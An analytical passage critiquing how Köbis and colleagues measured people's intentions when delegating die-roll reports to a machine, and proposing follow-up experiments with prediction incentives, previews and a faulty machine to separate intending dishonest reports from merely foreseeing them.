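Köbis and colleagues recorded what people chose, which doesn't show what they intended. In the third study, they also showed principals ten rolls after they had written their instructions, and asked what they had intended the delegate to report. Elsewhere the paper describes the same answers as what the principals *expected*, and a person can expect a false report without intending it. Principals who had avoided thinking about their intention while writing would also have had to make up an answer afterward. Principals classed 25 percent of their own instructions as asking for some cheating, while independent raters classed 40 percent that way. Some principals may have been hiding what they intended, and others may have written something that sounded like a request to cheat without having decided on it.

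A better experiment could keep the dial and vary what people know when they set it. One group would first predict what the machine would report at each setting, and would earn money for correct predictions. A second group could look at a free preview or skip it. A comparison group would do neither, because making a prediction might itself cause people to decide. If people had been avoiding the question of what the machine would report, they should tend to skip the preview, and the group that had to predict should choose accuracy more often than the comparison group. If most people had intended the false reports from the start, having to predict them should make little difference.

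Researchers could separate intending from foreseeing by checking whether people act when the outcome stops, since people who intend something try to restore it. Suppose that after three rolls the machine develops a fault and starts reporting the true numbers, and participants can restart it by pressing a button. In one version, their pay still depends on the reports. In the other, the profit setting pays a fixed 60 cents because it works faster, and it inflates the rolls only as a side effect, so the fault doesn't reduce their pay. People who predicted the false reports and wanted them as a means should press the button in the first version and have no reason to press it in the second. Someone who predicted them in the first version but doesn't press the button probably foresaw them without being committed to them. The button would have to be as vague as the dial, because if people had to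 type "report sixes", embarrassment might stop even those who had intended the false reports.
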